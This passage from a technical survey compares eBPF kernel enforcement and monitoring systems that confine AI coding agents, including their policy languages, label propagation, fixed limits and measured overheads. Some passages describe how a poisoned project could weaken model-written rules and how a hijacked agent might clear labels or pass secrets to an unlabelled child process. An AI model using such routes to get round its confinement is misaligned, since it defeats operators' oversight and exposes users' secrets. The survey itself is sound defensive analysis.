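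Each policy also stands for a formula in temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another. If R is reading `.env` and C is connecting, the formula is:

```
always not (once(R) and C)
```

`once(R)` is true from the first read onwards. Nested conditions can require events to happen in a set order. BPFence's rule against attackers who move between machines over SSH forbids running a program when `once(once(K) and S)` is true, where K is reading a key and S is connecting to an SSH port. An SSH connection made before the key was read doesn't satisfy the condition.

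BPFence's type system allows refusals and kills only in rules made up of controllable events. This check is stricter than it needs to be because it counts the history in the `when` clause as part of the rule. If a flag comes from a tracepoint, the compiler permits only an alert, even though the kernel could refuse the later action at an LSM hook. A rule like ActPlane's `tests-first` would fail this check because its `kill` depends on an exit code that ActPlane reads from a tracepoint.

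Galletta proves two theorems about the monitor, the state machine that the compiler derives from a policy. Soundness means the monitor reports a violation only if the events broke the policy as written. Completeness means it catches every violation, provided every relevant event reaches it and at least one event follows each missed deadline. Neither theorem shows that a policy matches its author's intention. If a rule is too broad, the monitor will refuse harmless actions even though both theorems hold.

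The proofs also cover only the state machine, not the C code that the compiler generates from it, and Galletta counts the compiler among the components that users have to trust. The code and the state machine can handle deadlines differently. For the earlier rule that a process must close every file within five seconds, the state machine keeps a deadline for each open file. The published pseudocode has room for only one deadline per rule and process, so opening a second file would overwrite the first file's deadline.

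BPFence can't fully express either of the two rules this section began with. Its `happened` flags never reset while the process is running, so a policy can require that tests ran at some point, but it can't require that they ran after the last edit. For the `.env` rule, the flag applies only to process A and its children, so process B, which read only the temporary file, could still connect. Ana could stop B by applying the policy to a whole cgroup instead, but one read of `.env` would then block every process in the group from connecting. Galletta leaves the tracking of data between processes to future work.

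### Who writes the rules, and at what cost

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a language model could write ActPlane rules. They gave a coding agent running GPT-5.5 each of 607 written policies, along with the project it came from and a guide to the rule language. All 607 translations compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. The work took 34 minutes and cost about $0.028 per policy, or roughly $17 in total. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a software engineer would cost about $11 per rule, or nearly $6,700 in total.

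A rule that compiles can still be wrong. Two language-model agents independently cross-checked every translation, and human reviewers read a random sample of 100. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many errors these checks found, so the figure of 607 out of 607 measures valid syntax, not accuracy. In a separate test with a different model as translator, overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 cases in which ActPlane interfered with permitted work. About two-thirds of the clauses in the 607 translations only notify the agent, so a mistake in one of them would produce a misleading message rather than block an action.

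A person has to spend time on every ContractWarden contract, but they only choose among three options for each file and don't have to learn a rule language. Cui and colleagues haven't studied how long people take or how often they choose badly. ContractWarden doesn't protect files that nobody lists.

BPFence is meant for people who understand both its policy language and the attack they want to block. The policies are short. Galletta rewrote four rules from Falco and a similar tool, Tetragon, in 7 to 16 lines each. A library of templates also makes policies easier to write, and includes one that forbids sending data to a given destination after reading a sensitive file. He does not report how long a policy takes to write.

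The model that writes ActPlane's rules reads the project to find the test command, but a project can contain malicious instructions that could influence those rules. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system whose model instead writes a policy for each task from only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a poisoned file can't influence the policy. These policies can depend on earlier actions, for example by allowing an email only after the agent has read the inbox. But like other tool-call guardrails, Sapien can't monitor what a script does once it is running.

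ActPlane's strongest rules have a weak point because the kernel treats every rule loaded before the agent starts as binding, whoever wrote it. If a model writes those rules after reading a project that an attacker has poisoned, the attacker could weaken them before they are loaded. Zheng and colleagues avoided this in their safety test by generating the rules from the task description alone.

### Over-tainting and the removal of labels

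Labels spread further than the data does. If process A writes only the word "done" to the temporary file, the file still gets the `.env` label, because the kernel programs track whole files, not their contents. ContractWarden assigns labels based on permissions, so a process can label a file by opening it for writing, even if it writes nothing. One labelled process that writes to a shared log can pass its label to every process that reads the log. This over-tainting causes the kernel to refuse harmless actions.

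The harness itself could lose network access. It usually reads a command's output through a pipe, and ContractWarden passes labels through pipes. If a test reads `.env`, and the harness belongs to the same restricted task, the harness would pick up the `no_egress` state along with the test results. It could then no longer reach the model's provider, and the session would stop. This block follows the rule as written, since the output might contain the password and the harness would send it to another company's servers. But Ana may be happy to share test results with the provider. An ActPlane rule can exempt chosen destinations, but the password could then be sent there with the results.

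The other remedy is to remove the label once the data is safe, which requires someone to decide when that is. The agent's own processes can't be allowed to decide, because a hijacked agent would clear the label and open the connection. ContractWarden has no way to remove a label during a task. Even if the user deletes the rule for `.env`, processes and files that already have the restriction keep it. Cui and colleagues suggest a trusted conversion program or a separately authorized release, but haven't built either.

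In ActPlane, a rule's author can clear its labels in their own domain and the domains below it, so an agent can't clear a label that came with Ana's rules. An author can also name a program whose output counts as safe, such as one that keeps the setting names in `.env` and removes the values. None of the 607 translated policies used this feature, so there is little evidence of how it works in practice. The program would also have to withstand manipulation by the agent, which may control its input.

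Zheng and colleagues suggest a simpler workaround, starting a fresh subprocess without the inherited labels. But they also list process creation as one way labels spread, and they don't explain which processes count as fresh. If a labelled process could start an unlabelled child, it could evade the rule by passing the child the password on the command line. If only a trusted launcher can start an unlabelled process, that process is safe but has to work without the labelled results.

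### Fixed limits

eBPF programs can't allocate memory freely, and the verifier has to establish that every loop ends. The designers therefore fix the size of tables and the length of searches in advance, and users run into the limits in different ways.

| Limit | System | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 128 rules at once | ActPlane | A large project may have to leave some rules out |
| 64 label bits | ActPlane | Rules that need more sources have to share labels, which makes refusals less precise |
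| 64 task bits | ContractWarden | The machine can run out of bits that are safe to assign |
| 32 directory levels | ContractWarden | New files deeper in a protected directory have no protection |
| 4,096 policy entries | ContractWarden | The daemon rejects a contract for a directory with too many files |
| Map size set at loading | BPFence | If the map fills up, the monitor can forget a deadline and miss a violation |

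Zheng and colleagues consider 128 rules sufficient because the largest project they studied had 66 policies. But their 607 policies became 1,283 lines of rules, or about two each. If the limit applies to lines, a project with 66 policies could need about 140, which is more than the limit.

The limit on directory depth is the more dangerous of ContractWarden's file limits because exceeding it triggers no warning. In tests, the rule for a protected directory matched at a depth of 31 levels but not at 32. People rarely nest folders that deeply, but an agent could do it on purpose. The limit of 4,096 entries is safer because the agent doesn't start until the user picks a smaller directory, though a folder of installed JavaScript packages can easily exceed it.

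The 64 task bits run out because ContractWarden cannot detect when a bit is free again. After a task ends, files it wrote may still carry its bit. If a new task received the same bit, a process that read one of those files would appear to belong to the new task, and the kernel would deny it access to the files that the new task's contract forbids. Cui and colleagues propose adding a generation number to each bit so that the kernel can distinguish old labels from new ones. Until that is added, it is safest not to reuse bits, which suits a laptop with a few agents much better than a server that starts hundreds of tasks a day.

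## Where does the added time come from?

A process waits at an LSM hook until the eBPF program there has finished. One wait is short, but a build can reach the hooks many thousands of times. The total depends on how often each operation occurs and how much longer it takes under enforcement:

```
added time = (opens    × added time per open)
           + (launches × added time per launch)
           + (writes   × added time per write) + ...
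```

overhead   = added time / native running time × 100%
```

Native running time is how long the same work takes without enforcement. A program that calculates for a minute and opens ten files will hardly slow down, but a search tool that opens every file in a project may spend most of its time on operations that the kernel checks.

The formula treats the time a call adds as fixed, which is only roughly true because processor cores that update the same map may have to wait for each other. The formula also gives total processor time, so the native figure must be total processor time too. When a build runs compilers on 24 cores at once, for example, the added time is spread over those cores.

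### The parts of one check

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages of work in a system that records what an agent's processes do to files. The system comes from the team that built ContractWarden, but it only observes. An enforcement system does similar work and also has to check rules.

Cui and colleagues didn't time the stages separately. Galletta timed several of them for BPFence, on a laptop running Linux 6.8 at a fixed processor speed. His test program opened and closed a file 100,000 times while counters in the kernel recorded how long the eBPF program at the `file_open` hook ran. Without BPFence, one open and close took 1,318 nanoseconds (ns), or about 1.3 microseconds (µs).

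| Part of the check | What happens | Time in BPFence |
|---|---|---|
| Hook dispatch | The kernel calls the eBPF program | Outside the counters |
| Identify the process | The program looks up the process and stops if no policy applies to it | 61 ns for the whole run |
| Identify the file | A kernel function rebuilds the file's full path | About 169 ns |
| Look up earlier actions | The program reads a stored flag from a hash map | About 19 ns per flag |
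| Check the rules | The program compares the event with each clause of the policy | About 3 ns per clause |
| Update the state | The program sets a flag or adds a label | No separate figure |
| Record the event | The program writes a record to the ring buffer | No separate figure |
| Read the record | A user-space process collects the record and logs it | Outside the counters |

A policy with a single clause added 240 ns to each open, or 18% of the native time. Finding the path took about 70% of that. When Galletta replaced the path with a number that needed no lookup, the added time fell to 71 ns. The kernel has already followed the path to an inode by the time it calls the hook, so BPFence has to turn the result back into text.

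The rules themselves added little time. Going from one clause to 20 raised the time from 240 to 295 ns. Conditions on earlier actions added more, because each needs its own map lookup. Ten of them brought the time to 432 ns.

### ActPlane's cost per call

Zheng and colleagues timed whole operations from the calling program, so their figures include hook dispatch. They ran each operation 10,000 to 100,000 times on one core of a fast desktop processor running Linux 6.15. The table gives the medians over seven trials, in microseconds.

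| Operation | Native | 1 rule | 32 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `exec` | 248.30 | 263.95 | 314.86 | 317.03 |
| `fork` | 48.94 | 52.06 | 74.05 | 69.33 |
| `open` | 0.58 | 1.24 | 6.92 | 13.40 |
| `connect` | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.98 | 3.17 |
| `write` | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

With 100 rules, opening a file takes 23 times as long as it does natively, while a write takes about three times as long regardless of the number of rules. Zheng and colleagues attribute the increase for opens to a path lookup followed by a scan through the rules, but they don't explain why write time doesn't grow with the number of rules. The likely reason is that `write` receives a file descriptor instead of a path. ActPlane can match the path when the process opens the file, so each later write needs only the bitwise OR that adds the process's labels to the file's. Another possible explanation, which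 the table can't rule out, is that few of the test rules applied to writes.

The extra time can still add up when a program makes many writes. With 32 rules, each write takes 0.52 µs longer. If a program opens a log file once and writes 1,000 short lines to it one at a time, the open takes about 6 µs longer and the writes take 520 µs longer in total. The added time would be far less if the program collected the lines and wrote them all at once.

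Differences of about 5 µs in the `fork` row are probably noise, because `fork` appears to get faster between 32 and 100 rules, and extra rules can't make a check faster. The native time for `connect` is too short to include an exchange with another machine, so it covers only the kernel's local work. Connecting to a distant server takes milliseconds, which would make the added 1 to 3 µs too small to notice.

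No rule matched during these tests, so the figures leave out the time it takes to record an event and pass a message back to the agent. Matches should be rare for rules that refuse an action but could be routine for rules that only notify the agent.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent's work involves 20,000 file opens and 50 process launches, with 32 ActPlane rules loaded. These counts are only illustrative. A launch consists of a `fork` and an `exec`, and subtracting the native times in the table gives the added cost of each operation:

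```
20,000 opens × 6.34 µs             = 0.127 s
50 launches  × (25.11 + 66.56) µs  = 0.005 s
                                     -------
added time                           0.131 s
```

The enforcement does the same work during a 60-second agent task as during a 2-second build, but it adds 0.2% to the running time of the task and 6.6% to that of the build. The processes in the agent task spend most of their time waiting for the model.

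A launch adds about 14 times as much time as a file open, but opens account for 97% of the total added time because there are so many more of them. Counting file opens is therefore a useful first step in estimating the overhead for another agent. A tracepoint can count them without any enforcement in place.

The formula also gives the call rate at which one type of operation alone causes an overhead of 1%. It is 0.01 divided by the added time per call:

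| Operation | 1 rule | 32 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| File opens per second | 15,200 | 1,580 | 780 |
| Process launches per second | 530 | 110 | 110 |
| Writes per second | 19,600 | 19,200 | 17,500 |

The 60-second task opens about 330 files per second of native running time, well below the threshold for 32 rules. The build opens 10,000 per second, more than six times that threshold.

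These rates come from a test that repeated one operation on one core, which keeps the relevant data in the processor's fastest memory. A real workload alternates between operations and may run on many cores, so the added time per call could be longer.

### Comparison with a model's turn

Zheng and colleagues write that the total overhead across a tool call's system calls is five to six orders of magnitude smaller than one turn of the language model, which they put at 2 to 10 seconds. For that to be true, the overhead per tool call could be at most 20 µs for a 2-second turn and 100 µs for a 10-second turn.

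Zheng and colleagues' table doesn't support this for tool calls that start a program. With 32 rules, one `fork` and one `exec` add about 92 µs, which is 22,000 to 109,000 times shorter than a model's turn, or four to five orders of magnitude. They don't specify whether the `exec` row already includes the `fork`. If it does, the added time is about 67 µs, and the result is much the same.

Most commands do much more than start one program. If Ana's `go test ./...` launches 20 processes and opens 2,000 files, again as an illustration, ActPlane adds 14.5 milliseconds. A model's turn is then only 140 to 690 times as long as that delay.

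The correction doesn't change the practical conclusion, since 14.5 milliseconds is still less than 1% of a 2-second turn, and Ana wouldn't notice it. But comparing the added time with the whole turn suits a single agent on an otherwise idle machine. On a server with dozens of agents, others use the processor while one waits for its model. An operator who wants to know how many agents fit on the server should divide the added time by the processor time the agents use, excluding the time they spend waiting.

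### The cost to processes under no policy

Cui and colleagues measured how much ContractWarden's system-wide eBPF programs slow processes unrelated to an agent. Their test program opened, read and closed a file a million times, first with a public file and then with a protected one. A third test spread 700,000 cycles over 14 files. They ran each test on Linux 7.0 in four configurations, with 30 measured repetitions in random order. The percentages are overheads relative to the first configuration, in which ContractWarden's programs were not loaded.

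| Configuration | Public file | Protected file | 14 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs loaded, test process under no policy | 14.1% | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Test process under a policy that allows everything | 33.6% | 34.8% | 20.3% |
| Full enforcement | 33.2% | 35.6% | 21.2% |

Loading the programs slowed a process under no policy by 7.7 to 14.1%. The added time per cycle was almost the same in all three tests, at 0.10 to 0.11 µs. The percentage was lower in the test with 14 files because a native cycle took 1.38 µs there, compared with less than 0.8 µs in the other two.

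Full enforcement added 0.26 to 0.29 µs per cycle. Every unrelated process that opens and reads files also incurs more than a third of this added time. Galletta's measurement of 61 ns for a process outside the policy fits this reasonably well, although the machines differ. BPFence ran one program per open, while a ContractWarden cycle passes through at least two hooks, one for the open and one for the read.

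Most of the remaining added time came from putting the process under any policy, even one that allowed everything, because the kernel programs then have to read and combine the labels of the process and the file. Adding restrictions to the policy took almost no more time. Cui and colleagues warn against concluding that policy lookups take no time, because the allow-everything policy may involve the same lookups, which find nothing.

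A loop that only opens and reads files is close to the worst case. At 0.10 µs of added time per cycle, an unrelated process would have to open and read 100,000 files per second to lose 1% of its time. Few desktop programs come near that rate, but a busy file server might. The server's owner gets no protection from the eBPF programs, so on a shared machine it makes sense to attach them only to the agent's cgroup.

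### Design choices that change the cost

The added time depends on the order of the steps as well as their number. BPFence checks whether a policy applies to the process before it finds the path, so it adds 61 ns for an unrelated process instead of the 240 ns that a one-clause policy takes. The first step takes the same time for 100 target processes as for one, because a hash map lookup doesn't slow down noticeably as the map grows.

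For files that existed when the task began, ContractWarden looks up device and inode numbers, so it spends no time finding the path. Each additional protected file adds a map entry but no extra rule to compare, which may be why a test with 14 files took about as long per cycle as a test with one.

Adding rules slows ActPlane far more than BPFence. Between 1 and 100 rules, each ActPlane rule adds about 0.12 µs to an open, roughly 40 times the 3 ns for a BPFence clause. ActPlane ran on the faster machine, so hardware doesn't explain the gap. BPFence's compiler turns each clause into a fixed comparison inside the eBPF program, while ActPlane keeps its rules in a table that it scans at each event. ActPlane's rules can also involve labels and gates, so the two figures don't measure equal work.

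In exchange for the added time, ActPlane lets an agent add a rule during a session, and the new rule reaches the kernel in 26.3 µs on average. With BPFence, someone has to compile a new program and have the daemon load it. The compiled form is better for a fixed policy on a server, but an agent that writes rules for its sub-agents as it works needs something like ActPlane's table. It can limit the added time by loading few rules.

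#### Hash maps and object storage

A program can keep a process's state in a hash map, under the process ID, or in task storage, which is attached to the process. Task storage should be faster because it avoids a search by process ID. In the Agent-Warden tests, Cui and colleagues compared hash maps with task storage and its equivalent for inodes. Their workload launched processes and read, wrote and renamed files, in a cycle repeated 1,000 times. They measured it in 90 rounds on each of two machines.

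On a 16-core AMD desktop processor, the hash map version added 0.2% to the running time and the object storage version added 1.1%. On an 8-core ARM processor, both added 3.5%, so object storage was no faster on either machine. The AMD results varied by more than a percentage point from round to round, but with 90 rounds the difference between the averages is probably real. Cui and colleagues can't trace that difference to a particular step because they timed only the whole workload.

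Speed is thus a weak reason to prefer object storage. Its protection against reused process IDs is a better one.

The same test shows that percentages carry over poorly between machines, because a slower processor doesn't slow every part of the work equally. The ARM processor took about five times as long as the AMD one to run the workload natively, but Agent-Warden's added time with object storage was about 17 times as long, at 0.29 seconds on ARM compared with 0.017 on AMD.

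#### Filtering in the kernel or in user space

If the kernel program reports every event and leaves the filtering to a user-space process, each event adds the time to write a ring buffer record and process it in user space. Filtering in the kernel first, as ActPlane does, reduces the added time for harmless events to that of the check. Agent-Warden needs a fuller record because its user-space process rebuilds the chain of causes between processes and files, so it reports each relevant operation, but only after the operation has succeeded.

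Running time doesn't reflect all of this work, because the user-space process can run on a different core while the agent continues. On the AMD machine, Agent-Warden with object storage lengthened the test by 1.1% and raised system processor time by 2.5%. The two percentages have different bases, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much of the work the user-space process did. On a machine with no idle cores, the work would add running time that doesn't show up on a 16-core desktop.

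If the program reading the records falls behind, the system must either make the agent wait or lose records. ContractWarden drops records when its 256 KiB ring buffer is full and counts the losses. This avoids delaying the agent but can leave gaps in the log. A full buffer doesn't affect whether the kernel refuses an operation. In 30 repetitions of its security tests, ContractWarden counted no lost records.

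### Static calls

Hook dispatch also adds time, though kernel developers have reduced this delay. The administrator sets the order of the security modules at boot, so the LSM framework used to keep their functions in a linked list and call each one through an address stored in memory. Processors normally predict where such an indirect call will lead and start executing the code there early. Spectre-family attacks exploit these predictions to leak data. To block them, kernels use a code sequence called a retpoline, which prevents the prediction but slows every indirect call.

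This affected BPF LSM more than other modules because it registers a default function at every hook, even where no eBPF program is attached. *Reduce overhead of LSMs with static calls* (Singh, 2024) proposed that the kernel write the calls directly into its own code at boot, so that it no longer has to read the function addresses from a list. This is possible because the addresses of all possible functions are known when the kernel is compiled, and only their order remains open until boot.

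Singh used Unixbench, a set of standard speed tests, to compare kernels with and without the change while BPF LSM and SELinux were both active. Higher throughput is better.

| Test | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|
| Sending data through a pipe | 9.5% |
| Writing a file in blocks of 1,024 bytes | 6.6% |
| Switching between processes through a pipe | 3.0% |
| Basic system calls | 2.8% |
| Creating processes | 2.3% |
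| Running a new program | 1.9% |
| Running shell scripts | 1.5% |

Sending data through a pipe is a short operation that calls a hook each time, so a small time saving is a large share of its total time. Launching a program takes far longer, so a similar saving makes almost no difference.

The change became part of Linux 6.12 in 2024. ActPlane and ContractWarden were measured on newer kernels that include it, so their results already reflect the benefit. Galletta used Linux 6.8, but the change would hardly affect his per-call figures because his counters start only once the eBPF program runs. You can't always tell from a kernel's version number whether it includes the change. According to *lsm*, a Red Hat change request by Mosnáček, the company copied static calls into the older kernel of its version 9 system, partly to avoid a slowdown from the fix for a newly discovered processor vulnerability.

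When Google developers first proposed static calls in 2020, James Morris, who then maintained the kernel's security code, wondered whether the time a hook spends on real work would far exceed the time saved. Singh (2020), in *[RFC] security*, replied that the main goal was to help when BPF LSM adds a function to every hook. The later measurements support both points. Static calls save a few per cent on operations that last about a microsecond, which is probably some hundredths of a microsecond. That hardly matters to an agent under 32 ActPlane rules, which add 6 µs to each open. It matters more to unrelated processes, because almost all of their added time comes from the dispatch at every hook.

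Singh also wrote a patch that would have switched off BPF LSM's function at any hook without an eBPF program. This would have avoided the empty call and stopped some hooks from behaving differently merely because a function is present. Singh dropped the patch during a review discussion that included Moore (2024), who maintains the LSM framework, so static calls make the empty call faster but don't remove it.

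A machine with `bpf` in its list of security modules therefore spends a little extra time at every hook, even before anyone loads a policy. ContractWarden's measurements don't include this overhead. The four configurations alternated in random order on a running system, so BPF LSM was almost certainly active in the baseline too. An administrator who is enabling BPF LSM for the first time should compare running times before and after the restart, as well as with and without a policy.

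## How much do AI workloads slow down?

Published overheads for eBPF systems built for AI agents range from 0.2% to 179%. The low figures come from whole tasks, such as a coding session or a software build, and the highest come from a program that only opens, reads and closes files. The tests also differ in machine, number of runs, and whether the system could refuse an action or only record it.

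### Coding agents and software builds

Zheng and colleagues measured ActPlane's overhead by replaying 68 agent tool actions, which started 20 Bash subprocesses, on the 24-core Intel desktop from their per-call tests. The replay took 1.9% longer with 32 rules loaded. They also built the Linux kernel from scratch with 24 parallel jobs. The build took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and at most 8.4% longer with 100. They ran each configuration three times, and no rule matched in any run.

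Three runs are few for measuring a difference as small as 1.9%, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. In the Agent-Warden tests on an AMD desktop processor, the overhead varied by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points from round to round. If the ActPlane replay varied as much, its three-run average could easily be off by more than a percentage point.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the low overhead in the replay, 1.9%, to the pauses while the model works, but they don't report how long the replay's pauses were. Their per-call times suggest that these pauses were shorter than real ones. At 2 to 10 seconds per turn, 68 turns take 136 to 680 seconds, so a 1.9% overhead would add 2.6 to 12.9 seconds. With 32 rules, each file open takes 6.34 µs longer, so adding even 2.6 seconds would require about 400,000 opens, or 6,000 per tool action. Few tool calls open that many files. In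 a live session with full-length pauses, the overhead would probably be well below 1.9%.

The build results also give a rough idea of which operations cause the overhead. Going from 32 to 100 rules doubles the added time per open but barely changes it for a process launch or a write. This raised the build's overhead from 6.5% to at most 8.4%, so opens probably account for only about 2 of the original 6.5 percentage points. The rest must come from operations such as launches, writes and perhaps reads. Counting file opens is therefore not enough to predict the overhead of a build, which starts at least one process for nearly every source file.

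*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor of the same name on a live agent. The monitor records what the agent's processes do and captures the agent's messages to and from the model by attaching eBPF programs to the encryption library in user space. It can't block anything. For each task, the team ran Claude Code three times with AgentSight and three times without it, on a server with Linux 6.14.

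| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead was 2.9%, consistent with the advertised "less than 3%", but two of the three tasks had an overhead of 3% or more. Compiling had the lowest overhead, which is odd because it should involve the most processes and files.

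The most likely explanation is that the model itself took longer in some runs. Writing code took 1.1 seconds longer with AgentSight, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much. *Understanding eBPF monitoring performance overhead*, a guide from groundcover, which sells eBPF monitoring, quotes a benchmark in which an empty eBPF program attached to a user-space function takes about 1.7 µs per call. At that rate, adding 1.1 seconds would require about 650,000 calls to the encryption library in 22 seconds. AgentSight's programs do more than an empty one, but even if each call took ten times as long, the number of calls required would be implausibly high for a text conversation.

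### Synthetic tests and servers

Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the model out of their Agent-Warden tests. The overhead was 0.2 to 1.1% on the AMD processor and 3.5% on the ARM one. Given the variation between rounds, the 0.2% is indistinguishable from zero.

Galletta tested BPFence on nginx, a web server that resembles a service an agent might call but isn't itself an AI workload. The server ran on a four-core laptop and returned a 1-kilobyte file as fast as it could to 100 open connections. Galletta loaded the SSH rule described earlier and a rule that restricts any shell the server starts. Across ten 30-second trials, throughput fell 5.5%, from 155,798 to 147,223 requests per second, which means each request took 5.8% longer. Neither rule fired, because nginx doesn't start shells or read SSH keys while serving files.

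For comparison, Galletta cites two older research systems that confine programs through LSM hooks. BPFContain had an overhead of 12.7 to 14.3% on the Apache web server, and BPFBox had 1 to 15% on a suite of standard benchmarks. He also cites an independent study that found an overhead of about 10% for both Falco and Tetragon in a test that repeatedly starts programs. The machines and workloads differ, so he treats the comparison as only indicative, but it suggests that a web server with enforcement typically loses several per cent of its speed.

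Tetragon's developers report lower figures. In *Tetragon 1.0*, Graf describes a Linux kernel build that generated about 1.5 million process events. Recording them added 1.68% to the build time, or 2.46% when Tetragon also wrote every event to disk. In a second test, a program opened network connections as fast as possible, and monitoring reduced the rate by 5.88%. Graf doesn't specify the machine or the number of runs. The kernel build is also less demanding than ActPlane's, because Tetragon recorded only program starts and exits, while ActPlane also checked file operations against its rules.

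### File operations in a tight loop

Cui and colleagues compared ContractWarden with ActPlane using the three file loops from their breakdown of ContractWarden's cost. They ran each loop natively, under ContractWarden and under a frozen version of ActPlane. They tested on a VMware virtual machine with eight virtual processors and on a physical machine with an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 processor. Both used Linux 6.15, with 30 measured runs per configuration in random order.

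The table shows the median running times converted to microseconds per cycle, assuming that each loop ran as many cycles as in the cost breakdown. The percentages are the overheads that Cui and colleagues report.

| Machine | Files | Native time | Added by ContractWarden | Added by ActPlane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Public file | 0.81 µs | 0.47 µs (58%) | 1.11 µs (137%) |
| Physical | Protected file | 0.83 µs | 0.51 µs (62%) | 1.41 µs (171%) |
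| Physical | 14 files | 1.42 µs | 0.51 µs (36%) | 2.54 µs (179%) |
| Virtual | Public file | 14.9 µs | 1.75 µs (12%) | 4.94 µs (33%) |
| Virtual | Protected file | 14.9 µs | 1.91 µs (13%) | 9.10 µs (61%) |
| Virtual | 14 files | 15.5 µs | 1.91 µs (12%) | 8.20 µs (52%) |

ActPlane's 137% overhead here is compatible with 1.9% on a replay of an agent's actions because the percentage depends on how long the work takes natively. On the physical machine, ActPlane added 1.1 to 2.5 µs per cycle, in the same range as the 0.7 to 12.8 µs per open in its developers' own tests. A loop cycle takes less than a microsecond natively, so an extra 1.11 µs more than doubles its time. The same 1.11 µs per open would add 1.1% to the build and 0.04% to the agent task in the earlier worked example.

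#### The gap between the two machines

ContractWarden's overhead was 12 to 13% in the virtual machine and 36 to 62% on the physical one. Cui and colleagues explain that the same fixed work takes up a larger share of a faster native run, and that scheduling by the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machine) also affects the results.

The explanation is only partly right, because the added time also grew in the virtual machine. ContractWarden added about 3.7 times as much time there, and ActPlane added 3 to 6 times as much. If ContractWarden had still added only 0.47 to 0.51 µs, its overhead would have been about 3%. The percentage was lower in the virtual machine because ordinary file operations slowed down even more, 18-fold for a single file and 11-fold for the set of 14.

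Cui and colleagues don't explain why file operations were 18 times slower on the virtual machine. Virtualization alone seldom causes a slowdown that large, because a hypervisor doesn't normally intervene in each system call. If an agent runs on a rented virtual machine where file operations are close to physical speed, as they often are, the overhead of such a loop could be closer to the physical machine's 36 to 62% than to 12%.

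The kernel or the setup may also affect the overhead. In the earlier breakdown on Linux 7.0, ContractWarden's overhead on these loops was 21 to 36%. The native times were similar, but ContractWarden added only a little over half as much time. Cui and colleagues warn against comparing absolute times between the two sets of runs and don't explain the difference.

#### Testing a competitor's system

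ContractWarden added less than half as much time as ActPlane, and as little as a fifth, but its own developers ran the comparison. They ran the same code on the same files with both systems, and first confirmed that ActPlane loaded properly and could refuse access. However, they also chose the workload, which was repeated reads of known files. This suits ContractWarden because it looks up a file by its number, while ActPlane works with paths. They also don't state how many rules ActPlane had loaded, and opening files under ActPlane takes longer as rules are added.

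ContractWarden is probably faster at opening and reading files. The comparison doesn't cover process launches or network connections, and ActPlane can enforce event-ordering rules that ContractWarden can't express. Cui and colleagues say the result is not an overall ranking, and they list realistic agent workloads as future work.

The next table collects the measurements, with throughput losses for nginx and the network test converted to extra time per request or connection.

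| System and mode | Workload | Machine | Runs | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane, 32 rules, none fired | 68 tool actions | 24-core Intel desktop | 3 | 1.9% |
| ActPlane, 32 rules, none fired | Kernel build | Same | 3 | 6.5% |
| ActPlane, 100 rules, none fired | Kernel build | Same | 3 | Up to 8.4% |
| AgentSight, observing | Three Claude Code tasks | Server, processor not stated | 3 | 0.4–4.9% |
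| Agent-Warden, observing | Synthetic agent cycle | 16-core AMD desktop | 90 | 0.2–1.1% |
| Agent-Warden, observing | Synthetic agent cycle | 8-core ARM | 90 | 3.5% |
| BPFence, two rules, none fired | nginx | 4-core Intel laptop | 10 | 5.8% |
| Tetragon, observing | Kernel build | Not stated | Not stated | 1.7–2.5% |
| Tetragon, observing | New network connections | Not stated | Not stated | 6.2% |
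| ContractWarden, enforcing | File loops | Virtual machine | 30 | 12–13% |
| ContractWarden, enforcing | File loops | Physical AMD machine | 30 | 36–62% |
| ActPlane (frozen), enforcing | File loops | Virtual machine | 30 | 33–61% |
| ActPlane (frozen), enforcing | File loops | Physical AMD machine | 30 | 137–179% |

Only two groups produced the results for the four systems designed for AI agents. ActPlane and AgentSight share several authors, and everyone who worked on Agent-Warden also worked on ContractWarden.

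### What stands behind "under 1%", "under 2%" and "under 3%"

Vendors and conference speakers often quote a single low figure for overhead, usually a share of processor time, which doesn't measure how much the agent slows down. Suppose a program keeps one core of a 32-core machine busy, or 3.1% of its capacity. If enforcement makes the program's work take 30% longer, the enforcement itself uses about 0.7% of the machine, so an administrator could truthfully report "under 1% CPU" despite the slowdown.

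The "under 1%" claim comes from Anand's slide deck *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level*, which covers monitoring servers that offer tools to AI models through the Model Context Protocol. The slides describe the figure as measured but give no workload, machine or method. One slide also lists "zero overhead" for unrelated processes, yet it describes a map lookup for each of those processes' system calls, so the overhead is small but not zero.

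Aurva, a security company, claims its monitoring system uses less than 2% of each machine's processor time at 50,000 requests per second. *From Packets to Agent Chains*, by Mandal and Garg, attributes the figure to internal testing but doesn't describe the hardware or baseline. The paper also mentions monitoring 5 million network calls a day, but that averages only 58 per second, so it isn't evidence of performance at 50,000. Aurva's system doesn't block anything, but the claim of "zero inline latency" is still too strong, because the process waits while an eBPF program captures an event, and only the later analysis happens separately.

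TigerGate, another security company, sells an agent that can enforce rules as well as monitor. TigerGate's *eBPF for Runtime Security* says the agent uses "less than 3%" of processor time "in production workloads", but doesn't name a workload or a machine. The same page lists 10 to 30% for ordinary user-space security agents, also without a source.

These figures may be correct for some workloads. groundcover collects published results that range from under 0.3% of processor capacity at the delivery company DoorDash to a 41% overhead in a 2026 workshop paper that traced many small, concurrent storage requests. It attributes most of the spread to the number of events per second, and concludes that calling a tool "lightweight" means little until someone measures it on the buyer's own machines. groundcover says the same caution applies to its own benchmark, in which a competing product, Pixie,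 used 32% more processor time than the application alone.

### Model serving and training

In the setups discussed so far, the model runs on a provider's servers, where enforcement on the agent's machine can't restrict it. A company that runs its own models might also want to restrict the serving or training processes. None of the tests above ran a model on a graphics processor (GPU), so their percentages don't apply to those processes.

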